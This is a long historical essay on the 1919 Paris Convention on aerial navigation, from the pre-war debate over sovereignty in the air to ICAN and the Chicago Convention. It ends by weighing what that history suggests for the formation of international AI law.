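# The 1919 Paris Convention on Aerial Navigation as a Precedent for AI Law

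## International law of flight before the treaty, 1899–1918

The Paris Convention, in full the Convention Relating to the Regulation of Aerial Navigation, was the first general treaty on flight between countries. Twenty-seven states signed it on 13 October 1919, and it came into force on 11 July 1922. Lawyers and policy scholars who work on artificial intelligence (AI) look back at it because governments agreed, within sixteen years of the first powered flight, on common rules for a young technology with obvious military value.

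A state approves a treaty's text by signing it, but is usually bound only after ratification, a later formal act that often needs a vote in parliament. States can also be bound without a treaty by customary law, which forms from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. Before 1919 no general treaty governed the air, and jurists disagreed about whether any customary law did.

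### Who controls the air

The dispute over who has authority over the air is older than the aeroplane. In 1870, during the siege of Paris, German troops brought down a balloon carrying an Englishman, a Mr Worth. The Prussian statesman Otto von Bismarck ordered him shot as a spy but later withdrew the order. Macbrayne (1956), in *Right of Innocent Passage*, traces the legal argument to that order, which implied that whoever controlled the ground also had authority over the air above it.

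The French jurist Paul Fauchille made the classic case against state sovereignty over the air in 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew. As Bogliolo Piancastelli de Siqueira (2020) explains in *Governing from Above*, Fauchille reasoned that a state can own only what it can occupy. It can enclose and hold land, but an aircraft only passes through the air, so no state can have property or sovereignty there. He also argued that a state able to appropriate the air would gain supremacy over the others, and that governments with sovereignty over the air could obstruct flight. His model was the sea, which Hugo Grotius had argued in the seventeenth century that nobody could own. John Selden had answered that a state could, but the lawyers of 1900 took it for granted that Grotius had won the argument.

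Fauchille always meant the freedom to be limited. In 1902 he put a draft code before the Institute of International Law, a private association of jurists. Its seventh article began "the air is free" but left states the rights they needed for self-preservation, which covered protection from spies and smugglers, public health and defence. He therefore wanted to keep most foreign flight above a minimum height, but he had trouble choosing one. He first set it at 300 metres, the height of the Eiffel Tower, then raised it to 1,500 in 1902 for fear of aerial photography. By 1910 he had lowered it to 500 and added a ban on photographs taken without permission. Ernest Nys, a Belgian who supported him, worried that the 1,500-metre limit would leave hardly any freedom.

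Other writers accepted state sovereignty over the air but limited it. The German jurist Franz von Holtzendorff ended it 1,000 metres above the highest point of the land, and François Pietri, in France, extended it to the range of guns. John Westlake, an English professor, set no ceiling but would have given foreign aircraft a right of innocent passage, meaning a right to cross a state's territory without harming it, as merchant ships cross coastal waters. The Institute rejected Westlake's proposal in 1906, by ten votes to six according to Macbrayne, though Bogliolo Piancastelli de Siqueira reports only three votes in its favour.

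Most of the arguments for full sovereignty came later, when aeroplanes were flying. The Dutch jurist Johanna Lycklama attacked the sea analogy in 1910, arguing that the air lies above the land rather than beside it, so everything in the air is a possible danger to those below. Sir Erle Richards, lecturing at Oxford in 1912, made the same argument from gravity. Harold Hazeltine, in London, objected that Fauchille took back much of the freedom he granted, since most flying would happen in the low zone he closed. Hazeltine preferred full sovereignty with no right of passage for the time being, because each state could then grant access gradually, by agreement, as it learned what flight would bring. Another argument was that if the air was free, a state that wanted to stop an aircraft had to show that the aircraft had done something wrong. Macbrayne notes that none of the three expected sovereignty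 to hold back air travel, but they were too hopeful about that.

Lycklama saw little practical difference between most writers on the two sides. According to Sand, de Sousa Freitas and Pratt in *An Historical Survey of International Air Law before the Second World War*, the largest group wanted international law to limit what a state could do in its own air, though its members could not agree on how far. Governments did not adopt this group's view.

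### Balloons over the frontier

At first, governments dealt with the air mainly as a means of bombardment. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, Russia proposed a ban on throwing explosives from balloons. A sub-committee voted to make the ban permanent, but the American military delegate, Captain Crozier, moved to limit it to five years, and the conference adopted the five-year version. Macbrayne thought the time limit may have saved the proposal from outright rejection. According to *International Aerial Navigation and the Peace Conference*, an article in the American Journal of International Law, one reason states gave for accepting the ban was that aviation was still so undeveloped.

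The 1899 ban expired in 1905. The second Hague conference adopted a new one in 1907, to last until the close of a third conference, but by Macbrayne's count 17 states did not join it, including France, Germany, Italy and Russia. ICAO's *The Paris Convention of 1910*, a history from the United Nations agency for civil aviation, treats the 1899 ban as simply not renewed, which was the effect among the leading air powers on the Continent. Britain, which had not ratified the 1899 ban, supported the new one. The American lawyer Arthur Kuhn, whom Macbrayne quotes, could explain these reversals only by changes in what each power could build. Germany had spent heavily on airships, and Britain had a navy whose value aircraft might reduce.

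In December 1908 the French cabinet responded to peacetime flights from Germany by resolving to call an international conference. At least ten German balloons had come down in France that year with more than 25 aviators aboard, most of them German officers, as Sand and colleagues report. In March 1909 the prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, told local officials to hold each foreign balloon until its crew had paid customs duty, to take the pilot's name and any military rank, and to find out whether the flight was purely scientific. When a German balloon landed near Longwy that August, the police took its camera and the customs officers demanded 500 francs. A few days earlier, on 25 July, Louis Blériot had flown from France to Dover without asking permission or carrying identity papers.

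### The 1910 conference

Delegates from nineteen European states met in Paris from 18 May to 29 June 1910. ICAO lists the nineteen by name, though Macbrayne counts eighteen. France invited only European states because nobody expected aircraft from other continents to reach Europe. Britain sent four delegates, and the War Secretary told Parliament that some of them were military men (Hansard, 1910).

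In six weeks the delegates drafted most of a treaty: 55 articles in seven chapters, with three annexes on registration marks, the characteristics of aircraft and the rules of air traffic. The Spectator's *The Laws of the Air* (1910) describes its contents. States would register balloons as they registered ships and exchange their lists every January. Pilots would carry certificates of competence. A state could close zones of its territory to flight if it marked them on charts and sent the charts to the other parties. It could also develop any photographs it found on a foreign airship that landed. The draft was mainly about balloons, and it covered aeroplanes only on international journeys, although Blériot had flown one across the Channel the summer before.

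Articles 19 and 20, which were to set the terms on which a state must admit foreign aircraft, remained blank. On 29 June Admiral Gamble, who led the British delegation, asked for an adjournment so that his government could study the draft. In most later accounts, the conference ended there. But The Spectator reported in the week of 29 November that the conference had met again on that date and agreed to the British ambassador's motion to adjourn indefinitely.

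The common explanation for the failure of the 1910 Paris conference is that France and Germany believed the air was free, while Britain believed states had sovereignty over it. A secret report of February 1913 by a sub-committee of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence offers good contemporary support for this. The sub-committee granted that the conference had "technically" broken down over detailed rules for admitting foreign aircraft, but held that in practice the cause was the disagreement in principle over sovereignty. The American air lawyer John Cobb Cooper rejected this explanation in *The International Air Navigation Conference, Paris 1910* (1952). He said the obstacle was the purely political question of what restrictions a state could place on the aircraft of other treaty members, and whether it had to place the same ones on its own.

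The texts that Macbrayne reproduces support Cooper. The German draft accepted each state's sovereignty, if reluctantly, but asked states to admit one another's aircraft in principle and treat them no worse than national ones. The German delegates did not claim that the air was free to all, although the British committee later wrote that they had. The British offered to admit foreign aircraft as a matter of "international courtesy", and kept the right to impose whatever restrictions they thought national defence required. Under the German rule, a government that wanted to keep private German airships away from a dockyard would have had to keep its own private airships away as well. The only strictly legal point still dividing the two sides was the rights of landowners in the air above their property, and Britain had offered to take "all practical measures" to bring its law into line.

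The committee's version also served its aim of getting Parliament to assert sovereignty by statute, and Colonel Macdonogh, who signed the report, had argued the British case in Paris. Still, the two explanations are closer than Cooper made them sound. A duty to treat foreign aircraft like one's own limits sovereignty, and the British refused it because it would benefit Germany. In April 1910 Lord Montagu had told the House of Lords that Germany had as many airships as all other states combined. Macbrayne concludes that fear of this fleet made the conference fail. A writer in The Spectator compared open airspace to a Channel tunnel and thought it "much better to agree to nothing for a while".

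### States close the air

Without a treaty, governments turned to national legislation. British officials drafted a bill in 1910 that covered the same ground as the Paris draft and opened with a claim of sovereignty over the air above all the king's dominions. They wanted it partly to show resolve if the conference resumed and to set an example for smaller states under pressure to accept freedom of the air. Parliament never found time for the bill. It instead passed the short Aerial Navigation Act of 1911, after aeroplanes had flown low over the crowd at the University Boat Race and an accident in Paris had killed the French war minister. The Committee of Imperial Defence complained in 1913 that the Act allowed the government to restrict flying only to protect the public from danger, not for national defence. ICAO's history is therefore wrong to describe the Act as a power to close British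 airspace for reasons of defence.

By then the committee had a list of incidents. In June 1912 the Zeppelin *Victoria Luise* had flown uninvited over Dutch fortifications at 300 feet, and that September another, the *Hansa*, had appeared at Copenhagen during a visit by British cruisers. According to its report, the committee most feared spying on defence works and the bombing of dockyards and magazines as the first act of a war. It admitted that it could not measure the danger from bombs, because Britain had no large airship to experiment with, but it still proposed that the armed forces should be able to fire on aircraft that ignored signals to land. The report is dated 3 February 1913. Within four weeks Parliament had passed a second Aerial Navigation Act, and the Home Secretary had used his powers to close areas and stretches of coast and to name the places where aircraft from abroad must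 land.

France, where the free-air doctrine originated, had acted sooner. On 21 November 1911, three weeks after an Italian pilot in Libya dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane, a presidential decree barred foreign military aircraft from French territory. On 3 April 1913, a Zeppelin with German officers aboard came down at Lunéville, apparently lost in wind and mist. The French authorities investigated and released it, and the two governments set out to make rules for future landings.

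France and Germany agreed rules for flights between them in two letters of 26 July 1913, exchanged by the French ambassador in Berlin, Jules Cambon, and the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow. Military aircraft of either country could enter the other's air only by invitation or with authorisation. Civil pilots needed a permit, much like a visa, from a diplomat or consul of the country they meant to visit, and had to keep out of prohibited zones. Germany and Austria-Hungary had already used an exchange of notes to settle the status of military balloons in 1898. The content of the 1913 letters mattered more than their form, because Sand and colleagues read them as implicit recognition of sovereignty in the air, and they came from the two governments that had pressed hardest in 1910 for freedom to fly. Jurists were slower to accept sovereignty in the air. The Institute of International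 Law had voted in 1911 that international air traffic was free, subject to security measures, and it did not replace that resolution until 1927.

When war began in August 1914, the neutral states closed their airspace at once. The Netherlands prohibited foreign flights on 3 August, protested at violations and shot down aircraft that ignored the ban. Switzerland notified France and the Central Powers on 8 August of its own ban, which they did not contest and generally respected. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Spain also resisted incursions, as did Italy, Romania and others while they were still neutral. *Economic Regulation of Air Transport*, a later legal study, dates the end of the debate to this point, when both belligerents and neutrals accepted full sovereignty over airspace.

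The record has one gap as proof of customary law, which depends on states believing that the law requires what they do. In 1914 Britain apologised to Switzerland for a violation by British aircraft but added that the apology did not recognise any sovereignty over the air, although four years earlier it had broken up a conference rather than weaken that same sovereignty. One reservation probably counts for little against so much consistent practice, and Sand and colleagues treat the rule as generally agreed before 1919. But the practice came from frightened governments in wartime. It established that a state could refuse entry to foreign aircraft and left open how freely states ought to admit them in peacetime.

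That question became pressing because aviation had grown so much during the war. Britain had about 22,000 military aircraft by November 1918. For 1914, Sand and colleagues give two figures, "only twelve" in their main text and "some 150" in a footnote. The second is safer, since they tie it to August 1914 and to a 1922 book by Frederick Sykes, a wartime chief of Britain's air staff. By that figure, the fleet grew nearly 150-fold. Much of that capacity would need peacetime work. In 1917 the British government, which had been hostile to a convention in 1910, set up a Civil Aerial Transport Committee to plan for it. In their 1918 report, the committee's specialists approved the general lines of the bill that Parliament had never passed, including its claim of sovereignty over the air.

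## The 1919 Convention and its commission, 1919–1947

The peace negotiations after the First World War gave governments a second chance to conclude the treaty they had abandoned in 1910. Albert Roper, an air expert in the French government, suggested that France take it up. On 25 January 1919 Georges Clemenceau, who presided over the Paris Peace Conference, invited the main Allied powers to form an Aeronautical Commission. ICAO's *The 1919 Paris Convention* lists twelve member states, all from the winning side. Much of the commission's work concerned stopping Germany from rearming in the air.

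The Commission held its first working session on 17 March 1919 and began with principles. It adopted the American delegation's proposal of state sovereignty over the air, and the British asked for as much freedom of flight as public security allowed. In 1910 Britain had refused to promise foreign aircraft more than courtesy. The Dutch jurist Slotemaker, in *Freedom of passage for international air services* (1932), attributes the change to Britain's wish to lead in aviation and link its empire by air. He was campaigning for freer passage, but the British draft supports his account. It let foreign aircraft fly freely unless a state thought restrictions necessary for its security or for the lives and property of its people, and any restrictions had to apply equally to all nationalities.

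Legal, technical and military sub-commissions started work two days later, using British and French drafts of 26 articles each and the groundwork laid in 1910. The legal sub-commission had 41 articles by 11 April and the final number of 43 by 27 April, according to the American lawyer Bouve (1935), whose *Regulation of International Air Navigation under the Paris Convention* also gives the starting date. The technical experts wrote most of the eight annexes. Six delegations attached reservations to the draft that went to the conference's Supreme Council in July, and only Italy and Portugal withdrew theirs. The draft printed in the U.S. Senate's *International Air Navigation* (1919) still had an article on crimes committed in flight, which the signed text lacks.

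ICAO counts 27 states that signed the convention on 13 October 1919. Slotemaker counts 26 at first and three more later, perhaps because the treaty stayed open for signature until April 1920. It came into force on 11 July 1922, forty days after the French foreign ministry had received fourteen ratifications. Seven came from the British Empire, which ratified separately for Britain, India and five dominions.

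### Sovereignty and passage

In Article 1 the parties "recognise that every Power has complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the air above its territory, including its colonies and territorial waters. The wording suggests the drafters thought they were recording an existing rule. They wrote "every Power", which covers states that never joined, and chose a different verb for Article 2, where each party "undertakes" to allow the others innocent passage in peacetime. Slotemaker reads the two articles this way and holds that sovereignty had become customary law during the war.

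The Convention gave state sovereignty over airspace a basis in treaty law, where earlier evidence for the rule had come mostly from wartime practice. After 1919 most bilateral agreements and national laws borrowed the Convention's provisions, and debate shifted to how far a state should open its airspace. Peru, which had signed the Convention, declared the air above 3,000 metres free in 1921, but it did so by its own decree.

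Under Article 15, an aircraft from one member state could cross another without landing if it followed the route set by the state it was crossing. It had to land if the authorities signalled it to, and a state could require arriving aircraft to use a particular aerodrome. Article 3 allowed a state to close areas for military reasons or public safety, provided that it announced the closures beforehand and kept its own private aircraft out too.

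One sentence in Article 15 put much of this freedom in doubt. The legal sub-commission had written that international air "lines", meaning airline services, needed the consent of the states they crossed. The British delegates took "lines" to mean narrow routes on a map and objected that a pilot needed room to choose the best path, so the French suggested "ways" instead. The final text required consent for "international airways", which a government could take to mean either a corridor or a scheduled service. Roper later wrote that the agreement had rested on a misunderstanding. Slotemaker argues from the sub-commission's minutes that its members wanted even scheduled flights to cross freely if they did not land. Delegates discussed the sentence again in 1922, but nobody dared to propose a clearer one.

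### Aircraft and crews

The drafters took the idea of an aircraft's nationality from shipping. An aircraft had the nationality of the one state that registered it, and members exchanged their registrations every month. Only a state's own nationals could register an aircraft there. A company qualified if it, its chairman and at least two-thirds of its directors had that nationality.

The state of registration also certified that the aircraft was airworthy and licensed its crew, following minimum conditions in the annexes. Every other member had to accept these papers, so an aircraft that met the common conditions at home did not need a second certificate abroad. The one exception was that a state could refuse to recognise, for flights over its own territory, a licence that another country had issued to one of the refusing state's citizens.

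Military aircraft needed special authorisation to enter another member's airspace. An aircraft counted as military if its commander was in military service and had orders to fly it. An authorised military aircraft enjoyed, in principle, the privileges of a visiting warship, but a forced landing did not confer those privileges. Separate agreements between neighbours governed police and customs aircraft. The Convention also banned arms and explosives from international flights and let each state regulate cameras on board. In wartime, all parties regained their freedom of action.

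### How ICAN changed the rules

The Convention created a permanent body, the International Commission for Air Navigation (ICAN), which first met on the day the Convention came into force. ICAN collected and circulated information on flying, weather, wireless and aviation medicine, and it oversaw the publication of air maps. It gave opinions to governments that asked for them, proposed changes to the Convention and settled disputes about the technical rules. Disputes about the Convention's articles went to arbitration or to the new Permanent Court of International Justice. ICAN was formally under the direction of the League of Nations, which the peace conference had founded, but according to ICAO the League never tried to exercise authority over it.

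Seven sub-commissions did the technical work on operations, law, wireless, meteorology, medicine, maps and materials. Roper ran the Paris secretariat, which still had only 28 staff in 1939, according to ICAO's *ICAN's Global prospects reduced to regionalism*.

The technical rules were in Annexes A to G, which covered markings, airworthiness, log books, lights and air traffic, crew licences, maps and weather reports. Annex H dealt with customs. All eight had the same legal force as the Convention's articles, but ICAN could amend the first seven itself. Amendments often began with a practical problem on a particular route, which aviation officials from neighbouring countries studied at regional conferences before sending their results to ICAN. A sub-commission examined the technical side, and the full Commission voted. If three-quarters of all possible votes were in favour, the amendment took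 effect once ICAN had notified the member states, and no government had to sign or ratify it. To change an article, ICAN needed two-thirds of all possible votes to propose the new text, and every member then had to adopt it formally.

Amending the annexes was much faster than amending the articles. By 1923 Britain had published amendments to four annexes in *Convention for the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1923). Delegates signed the first ICAN amendment to an article in October 1922, but it took more than four years to come into force.

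ICAN interpreted its power broadly. In a resolution that Bouve quotes, it claimed the right to add to the annexes as well as rewrite them, provided it stayed within the Convention's general framework. But it could not create a new annex by itself. In 1935 its members signed a protocol for an Annex I on radio communications. Governments never ratified it, so the annex did not take effect, although radio was by then one of the main technical subjects in aviation.

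Some American lawyers thought that even the power to amend went too far. At an American Bar Association committee meeting, members suggested that joining the convention might hand US police power to a foreign commission, and that the Senate might lack the authority to approve this. Bouve, who sat on the committee, agreed that the annexes bound states as fully as the articles did, but denied that this transferred any police power. He described the annexes as a code to make the conduct of international flights uniform.

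### Votes for the five powers

The original Article 34 favoured five members: the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan. Each of them had the smallest whole number of votes that would give the five a combined majority. Every other state had one vote.

If 22 other states had joined the five powers, four votes each would have given the powers only 20, so each would have had five. Together they would have held 25 of the 47 votes, or about 53%. New members could not end this majority. With 25 other states, each power would have had six votes, and the five would have led by 30 to 25.

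In the example with 47 votes, the five could have settled any technical dispute by themselves, because a simple majority was enough. An amendment to an annex needed 36 votes, so they would also have needed 11 of the 22 smaller members. Any three of the five, with 15 votes, could have blocked it. The powers also paid more, since members shared ICAN's costs in proportion to their votes. According to Slotemaker, the argument for unequal votes was that countries with little or no air traffic could hardly expect the same rights as those with a great deal.

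### The states that stayed out

The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. ICAO gives ICAN's formal link to the League as one reason, since the Senate had kept the country out of the League. ICAO also says that American states rejected the Convention because it upheld sovereignty over the air. That explanation is hard to believe for the United States, because its own delegates had proposed the principle in 1919.

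Article 5 discouraged other countries from joining. In its original form, no member could admit an aircraft from a non-member state except by special and temporary permission. Slotemaker explains that the drafters aimed this at the defeated countries. The neutral states wanted air links with Germany and Austria, and at first none accepted the invitation to join. The article also caused trouble among the signatories, because a state that had signed but not ratified was still a non-member. The first few countries to ratify would have had to stop regular flights to and from the rest. They therefore waited until enough of them were ready to ratify, and when they ratified, they reserved the right to depart from Article 5 for other signatories and former neutrals.

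Spain objected to Article 34, which gave it fewer votes than France or Italy. In October 1926, shortly after leaving the League, it invited Portugal and the Latin American states to a conference in Madrid. The resulting Ibero-American Convention copied the Paris text almost word for word, but gave every state an equal vote, dropped the link to the League and let members admit whichever foreign aircraft they liked. Only seven states ratified it, and Sand and colleagues judge that its commission never became effective.

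The Pan-American Convention, which American states signed at Havana in 1928, did better, with sixteen ratifications by 1944. ICAO's *1928* traces the need for it to the United States' absence from the League and ICAN. The convention also followed the Paris model, but its technical material was in the main text instead of annexes, which made that material harder to amend.

### The protocols

ICAN's members answered the objections with a series of protocols. They signed one on Article 5 in London in October 1922 and a second on voting in June 1923. Both came into force on 14 December 1926. A third protocol, dated June 1929, revised eight articles.

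| | Text of 1919 | Protocols of 1922 and 1923 | Protocol of June 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 11 July 1922 | 14 December 1926 | May 1933 |
| Aircraft of non-members | Special, temporary permission only | Also under a special agreement that follows the Convention's rules | Members may make special agreements, in line with its general principles where possible |
| Votes | Permanent majority for the five powers | One for each state, with the British Empire counted as one | No change |
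| Majority to amend an annex | Three-quarters of all possible votes | The same, including at least three of the five powers | Three-quarters of the votes of states present and two-thirds of all possible votes |
| Air routes and airlines | Consent needed for "international airways" | No change | A state may require prior authorisation for airways and scheduled services |

The 1923 protocol introduced equal voting, although ICAO dates it to May 1933. The 1933 change removed the rule that an amendment needed the support of three of the five powers. With the United States absent, any two of the other four had been able to block an amendment.

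The first two protocols led some of the neutral states still outside the Convention to join. *Convention Relating to the Regulation of Air Navigation* (1934), a note in the American Journal of International Law, dates Sweden's accession to July 1927, Denmark's to October 1927 and the Netherlands' to November 1928. Both protocols took effect on the same day, so one cannot tell from these dates whether Article 5 or the unequal votes had been the greater obstacle.

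Germany, Austria, Hungary and Switzerland had still not joined the Convention. In 1928 Alfred Wegerdt, a senior official in the German communications ministry, published a list of changes that would meet his government's objections. ICAN responded by inviting non-members to an extraordinary session in Paris in June 1929. Delegates came from 43 countries, 17 of them non-members, and most of the debate was about the unclear sentence on airways.

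The delegates voted 27 to 4 that scheduled airlines should need authorisation rather than have freedom of passage. The United States, the British Empire, the Netherlands and Sweden voted against. Britain then proposed that states could refuse authorisation only on reasonable grounds. The delegates rejected this as a binding rule but unanimously adopted it as a recommendation. Slotemaker suspected that governments did not want the Permanent Court to decide what was reasonable. Critics in the Dutch parliament called the new text a step in the wrong direction, and the national airline campaigned against it. The Dutch government shared some of their doubts but ratified the protocol to secure its other provisions.

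The 1929 protocol also contained an early rule on automation, under which an aircraft "capable of being flown without a pilot" could not fly pilotless over another member's territory without special authorisation. The protocol weakened equal treatment in prohibited zones by allowing a state to let its own aircraft into a closed area in exceptional cases. The revised text, as printed in *Convention Relating to the Regulation of Aerial Navigation* (1919), keeps the equal-treatment clause and adds this exception, although Sand and colleagues write that the protocol removed the clause. A state could also now close all its airspace temporarily, without notice, as long as it treated all foreign aircraft alike.

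Thirty-seven states ratified the Convention. Bolivia, Chile, Iran and Panama later withdrew, which left 33 parties in 1940, when there were only about fifty sovereign states. Germany was close to joining in 1939. Russia and China kept their airspace closed to international traffic and never took part. ICAO concedes that ICAN was in some respects a regional organisation, most successful in western Europe.

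### Bargaining over routes

Governments soon saw that permission to cross their territory had commercial value. Sand and colleagues describe the opening of international routes as "hard bargaining" and say the dispute over Article 15 slowed the growth of air transport. A single country could block a long route by withdrawing its permission. Slotemaker thought this uncertainty was one reason private investors put so little money into European airlines, which depended on subsidies. He found it odd that ships had a right to enter foreign ports and use international waterways while airlines still had to fight for transit. Britain was more generous than most, and its Air Navigation Order of 1923 did not require foreign airlines to obtain authorisation.

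States also made heavy use of prohibited zones. Just before the Second World War, Italy closed its whole north-western, northern and north-eastern frontier to flight, along with twelve other areas. Closed zones on both sides of the Franco-German border made it practically impossible to fly near it. The Convention let governments close "certain areas" for military reasons but set no limit on their size or number.

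### From Paris to Chicago

The Chicago Convention, formally the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, was signed on 7 December 1944 and replaced the Paris and Havana conventions. Its drafters kept the Paris Convention's Article 1 on sovereignty almost word for word, as well as nationality by registration, the mutual recognition of certificates, prohibited zones and the need for special permission to fly military aircraft abroad. They settled the old argument about airlines in favour of the state being flown over by requiring its permission for any scheduled international service, whereas the 1929 protocol had only allowed a state to demand it. They also replaced ICAN with ICAO and kept technical annexes, but let a government depart from an international standard if it gave notice, which the Paris Convention had not allowed.

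Much of the Paris Convention's technical content carried over to the Chicago Convention. The twelve draft annexes from Chicago expanded the rules that ICAN had adopted before the war, and in 1945 ICAN's experts revised the Paris annexes to match the Chicago drafts, so that airlines would not face a sudden change. ICAN held its last session in Dublin in October 1946. The Chicago Convention came into force in April 1947, and ICAN closed on 31 December of that year. ICAO took over its assets, its Paris offices and some of its staff. Roper, ICAN's secretary general since 1922, had already taken the same post in the provisional organisation that became ICAO.

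## What aviation suggests about how AI law will form

Lawyers were comparing aviation with computer networks long before governments began to negotiate over AI. In *Past as Prologue*, a chapter written around 2000, Cuéllar looked for a model for international law against cyber crime. He also considered cooperation on narcotics, money laundering, the post and telecommunications, but found aviation especially promising. He based his case on the treaties against hijacking and sabotage that governments concluded from 1963 onwards. He described the Paris Convention as the start of the aviation system but said it created no duties directly relevant to cyber crime. He also credited it with letting the country of registration try crimes committed over international waters, although the article on crimes in flight appeared only in the 1919 draft and not in the final Convention.

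The Tokyo Convention of 1963 required states to return a hijacked aircraft to its commander but allowed them to leave the hijackers unpunished. The Hague Convention of 1970 required states to prosecute hijackers or extradite them. The Montreal Convention of 1971 applied the same duty to sabotage, including damaging navigation equipment and endangering a flight with false information. Cuéllar argues that each narrow treaty made the next one easier, because safer flights raised the value of the whole air network and gave governments more reason to accept new duties to protect it. He therefore proposed amending the Montreal Convention to cover computer attacks on the power grids and other systems that aviation needs. He also wanted a broad treaty on cyber crime, but expected governments to resist it as a threat to their sovereignty.

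His evidence that the treaties reduced attacks is weaker than his account of how they grew. By his figures, criminal acts against civil aviation killed 1,255 people in the 1970s, even though governments had concluded all three treaties by September 1971. ICAO reported only about ten acts of unlawful interference in 1998, but he accepts that better safety practices and technology contributed to the decline. Enforcement also depended on a few powerful states. In 1982 the G7 denied Afghanistan landing rights because it had neither prosecuted nor extradited the hijackers of a Pakistani airliner. On this model, AI law would begin with a few offences that nearly every government already wants to punish, and general rules on developing AI would come much later, if at all.

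### From new technology to new law

Other lawyers make a broader claim, that new technology generates international law. In *A View from 40,000 Feet* (Cardozo Law Review, 2001), Picker describes technology as an invisible hand that creates, alters and destroys international law. He takes a broad view across many technologies and tries out his method on export controls. Maas applies the claim to AI in *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019). He argues that new technology changes legal situations directly, by creating new entities or making new behaviour possible, and indirectly, by shifting incentives. According to the Institute for Law & AI's summary, his 2025 book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* adds that AI is changing international law and its institutions while they try to govern it.

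Few of these arguments rest on the 1919 treaty. Francis Lyall uses it most directly, as one case in a history of how sovereignty and technology together changed the law of the sea, telecommunications, space and several other fields, but he does not cover AI. Anyone applying the Paris Convention to AI has to supply the argument that when a technology crosses borders, states face a common problem that existing rules do not fit, and new law follows. Aviation went through that whole sequence between 1908 and 1919.

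AI crosses borders more easily than aircraft did, since a person in one country can use a system that runs in another. It is less clear that states face a common problem. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that many people in developing countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its misuse. He cites a United Nations advisory body, which found in 2024 that the G7 countries had joined all of the most prominent international AI initiatives it examined, while more than a hundred states had joined none. States' interests also differed in 1910, when Britain feared the German airship fleet, but nearly every government then wanted some say over foreign aircraft above its land. Governments do not yet share any concern about AI that widely.

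The weakest part of the argument is the claim that existing rules do not fit. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Maas's book, Chesterman (2026) agrees with Maas that AI, unlike space travel, mostly speeds up and transforms activities that already fall within some country's jurisdiction. Maritime law long defined a ship as a manned vessel, and many countries make it an offence to leave a car unattended, but legislators can amend such rules without creating a new field of law. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that states already have an international duty to regulate AI. It relies on the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. The paper cites the principle's use in agreements on chemicals and biotechnology, but also quotes a 2006 statement that no international court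 had recognised it as general or customary law. Jurists before 1914 had a similar disagreement about the air.

Chesterman sees one real gap, the absence of prohibitions on AI that people could not control or contain. He would also add minimal transparency rules, so that one could always trace an AI system's actions back to a person, company or state.

New law may also fail to form. Parties to a United Nations weapons convention began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and government experts have met every year since 2017, but they still disagree about what counts as such a weapon. Chesterman observes that the states most able to deploy these weapons have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. The leading air powers in continental Europe were similarly unwilling to accept the 1907 ban on bombing from balloons. Picker warns that a treaty can come too late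 to be relevant, or too early to manage the technology accurately. The 1910 draft would probably have come too early, since it was mainly about balloons.

Some scholars object to accounts like this one, which treat law as the cure for technological disruption. The *Introduction to the Symposium on Critical International Law and Technology* calls such work "solutionist" and contrasts it with a growing body of research on domination. The criticism applies to the 1919 convention, in which the victors gave five powers a permanent majority of the votes.

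### Fast lawmaking or long preparation

The 1919 treaty is better evidence for the value of preparation than for the speed of international law. It came sixteen years after the first powered flight, and lawyers drafted its articles in weeks, but they drew on nearly two decades of argument among jurists. Lyall notes that, apart from sovereignty, the 1919 conference adopted most of the 1910 draft. The war had already settled the dispute over sovereignty.

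Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. He cites the League of Nations after the First World War, the United Nations after the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He acknowledges that states sometimes act quickly without one, as with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Aviation partly fits his account. The war led governments to agree, but most of the text they agreed on predated it.

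If AI law forms the same way, much depends on what governments have drafted before a crisis. The nearest equivalent to the 1910 draft is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, find large gaps in it, including exceptions for private companies, national security and defence. They also expect many states to stay out because those states had little part in the negotiations.

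Smaller scares about AI have so far led to national measures, as scares about aircraft did in Britain and France between 1911 and 1913. According to Chesterman, concern about cybersecurity had by mid-2026 led the Trump administration to provide for government scrutiny of the most advanced AI models before release, though companies could choose whether to take part.

### Sovereignty over AI

Airspace sovereignty is the Paris Convention's best-known rule and the hardest to carry over to AI. An aircraft crosses mapped borders and has the nationality of the one state that registered it. An AI model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy to many countries, or keep on one server and let people use from anywhere. No treaty gives it a nationality. Jurists before the First World War defended sovereignty over the air by arguing that things fall from aircraft onto the people below, but an AI system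 can do harm in a country where no part of it is located.

The usual reply is that computing always happens in a physical place. Cuéllar, writing about the internet, granted that airspace is more obviously tied to territory than cyberspace. But he argued that online transactions also take place in real space, and that the law only has to choose between the user's location and the server's. The argument is stronger for advanced AI, because companies need large data centres and specialised chips to build it. Chesterman describes computing power, cloud services and model development as chokepoints that a few firms control from a few jurisdictions.

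American export controls on advanced chips show that a government can use those chokepoints to limit what other countries build. In January 2025 the United States also adopted controls on the weights of some advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce that rule and moved to rescind it, but kept controls on chips. Chesterman takes this as evidence that states do have power over AI, but that this power depends on who governs.

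The chip controls also give the advantage to the supplying state, which can refuse to export. Under the 1919 Paris Convention, a state beneath an air route could hold up traffic even if it had no aircraft industry. A country with no chip industry and few data centres now has much less to bargain with.

A rule that each state has exclusive authority over AI on its territory would confirm that a government may inspect or close a data centre, ban a foreign AI service from its market and set conditions for both. Most governments probably believe they can do this already. The rule would not establish which state is responsible for a model that a company trains in one country, runs in a second and sells in a third, and it would do little about copies of model weights that anyone can download. It would not restrain a state where a company was building a dangerous system, and it might strengthen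 that state's case against outside interference. It would also leave open the terms on which countries give one another access to AI. The Paris Convention left a similar question about airlines unsettled, and governments bargained over routes for the next twenty years.

Governments may adopt such a rule anyway, because they often claim sovereignty out of fear. *Reimagining State Sovereignty in International Aviation Law* (Sharma, 2025) traces the airspace rule to anxiety about territorial security after the First World War. The British and French records show the same anxiety before the war.

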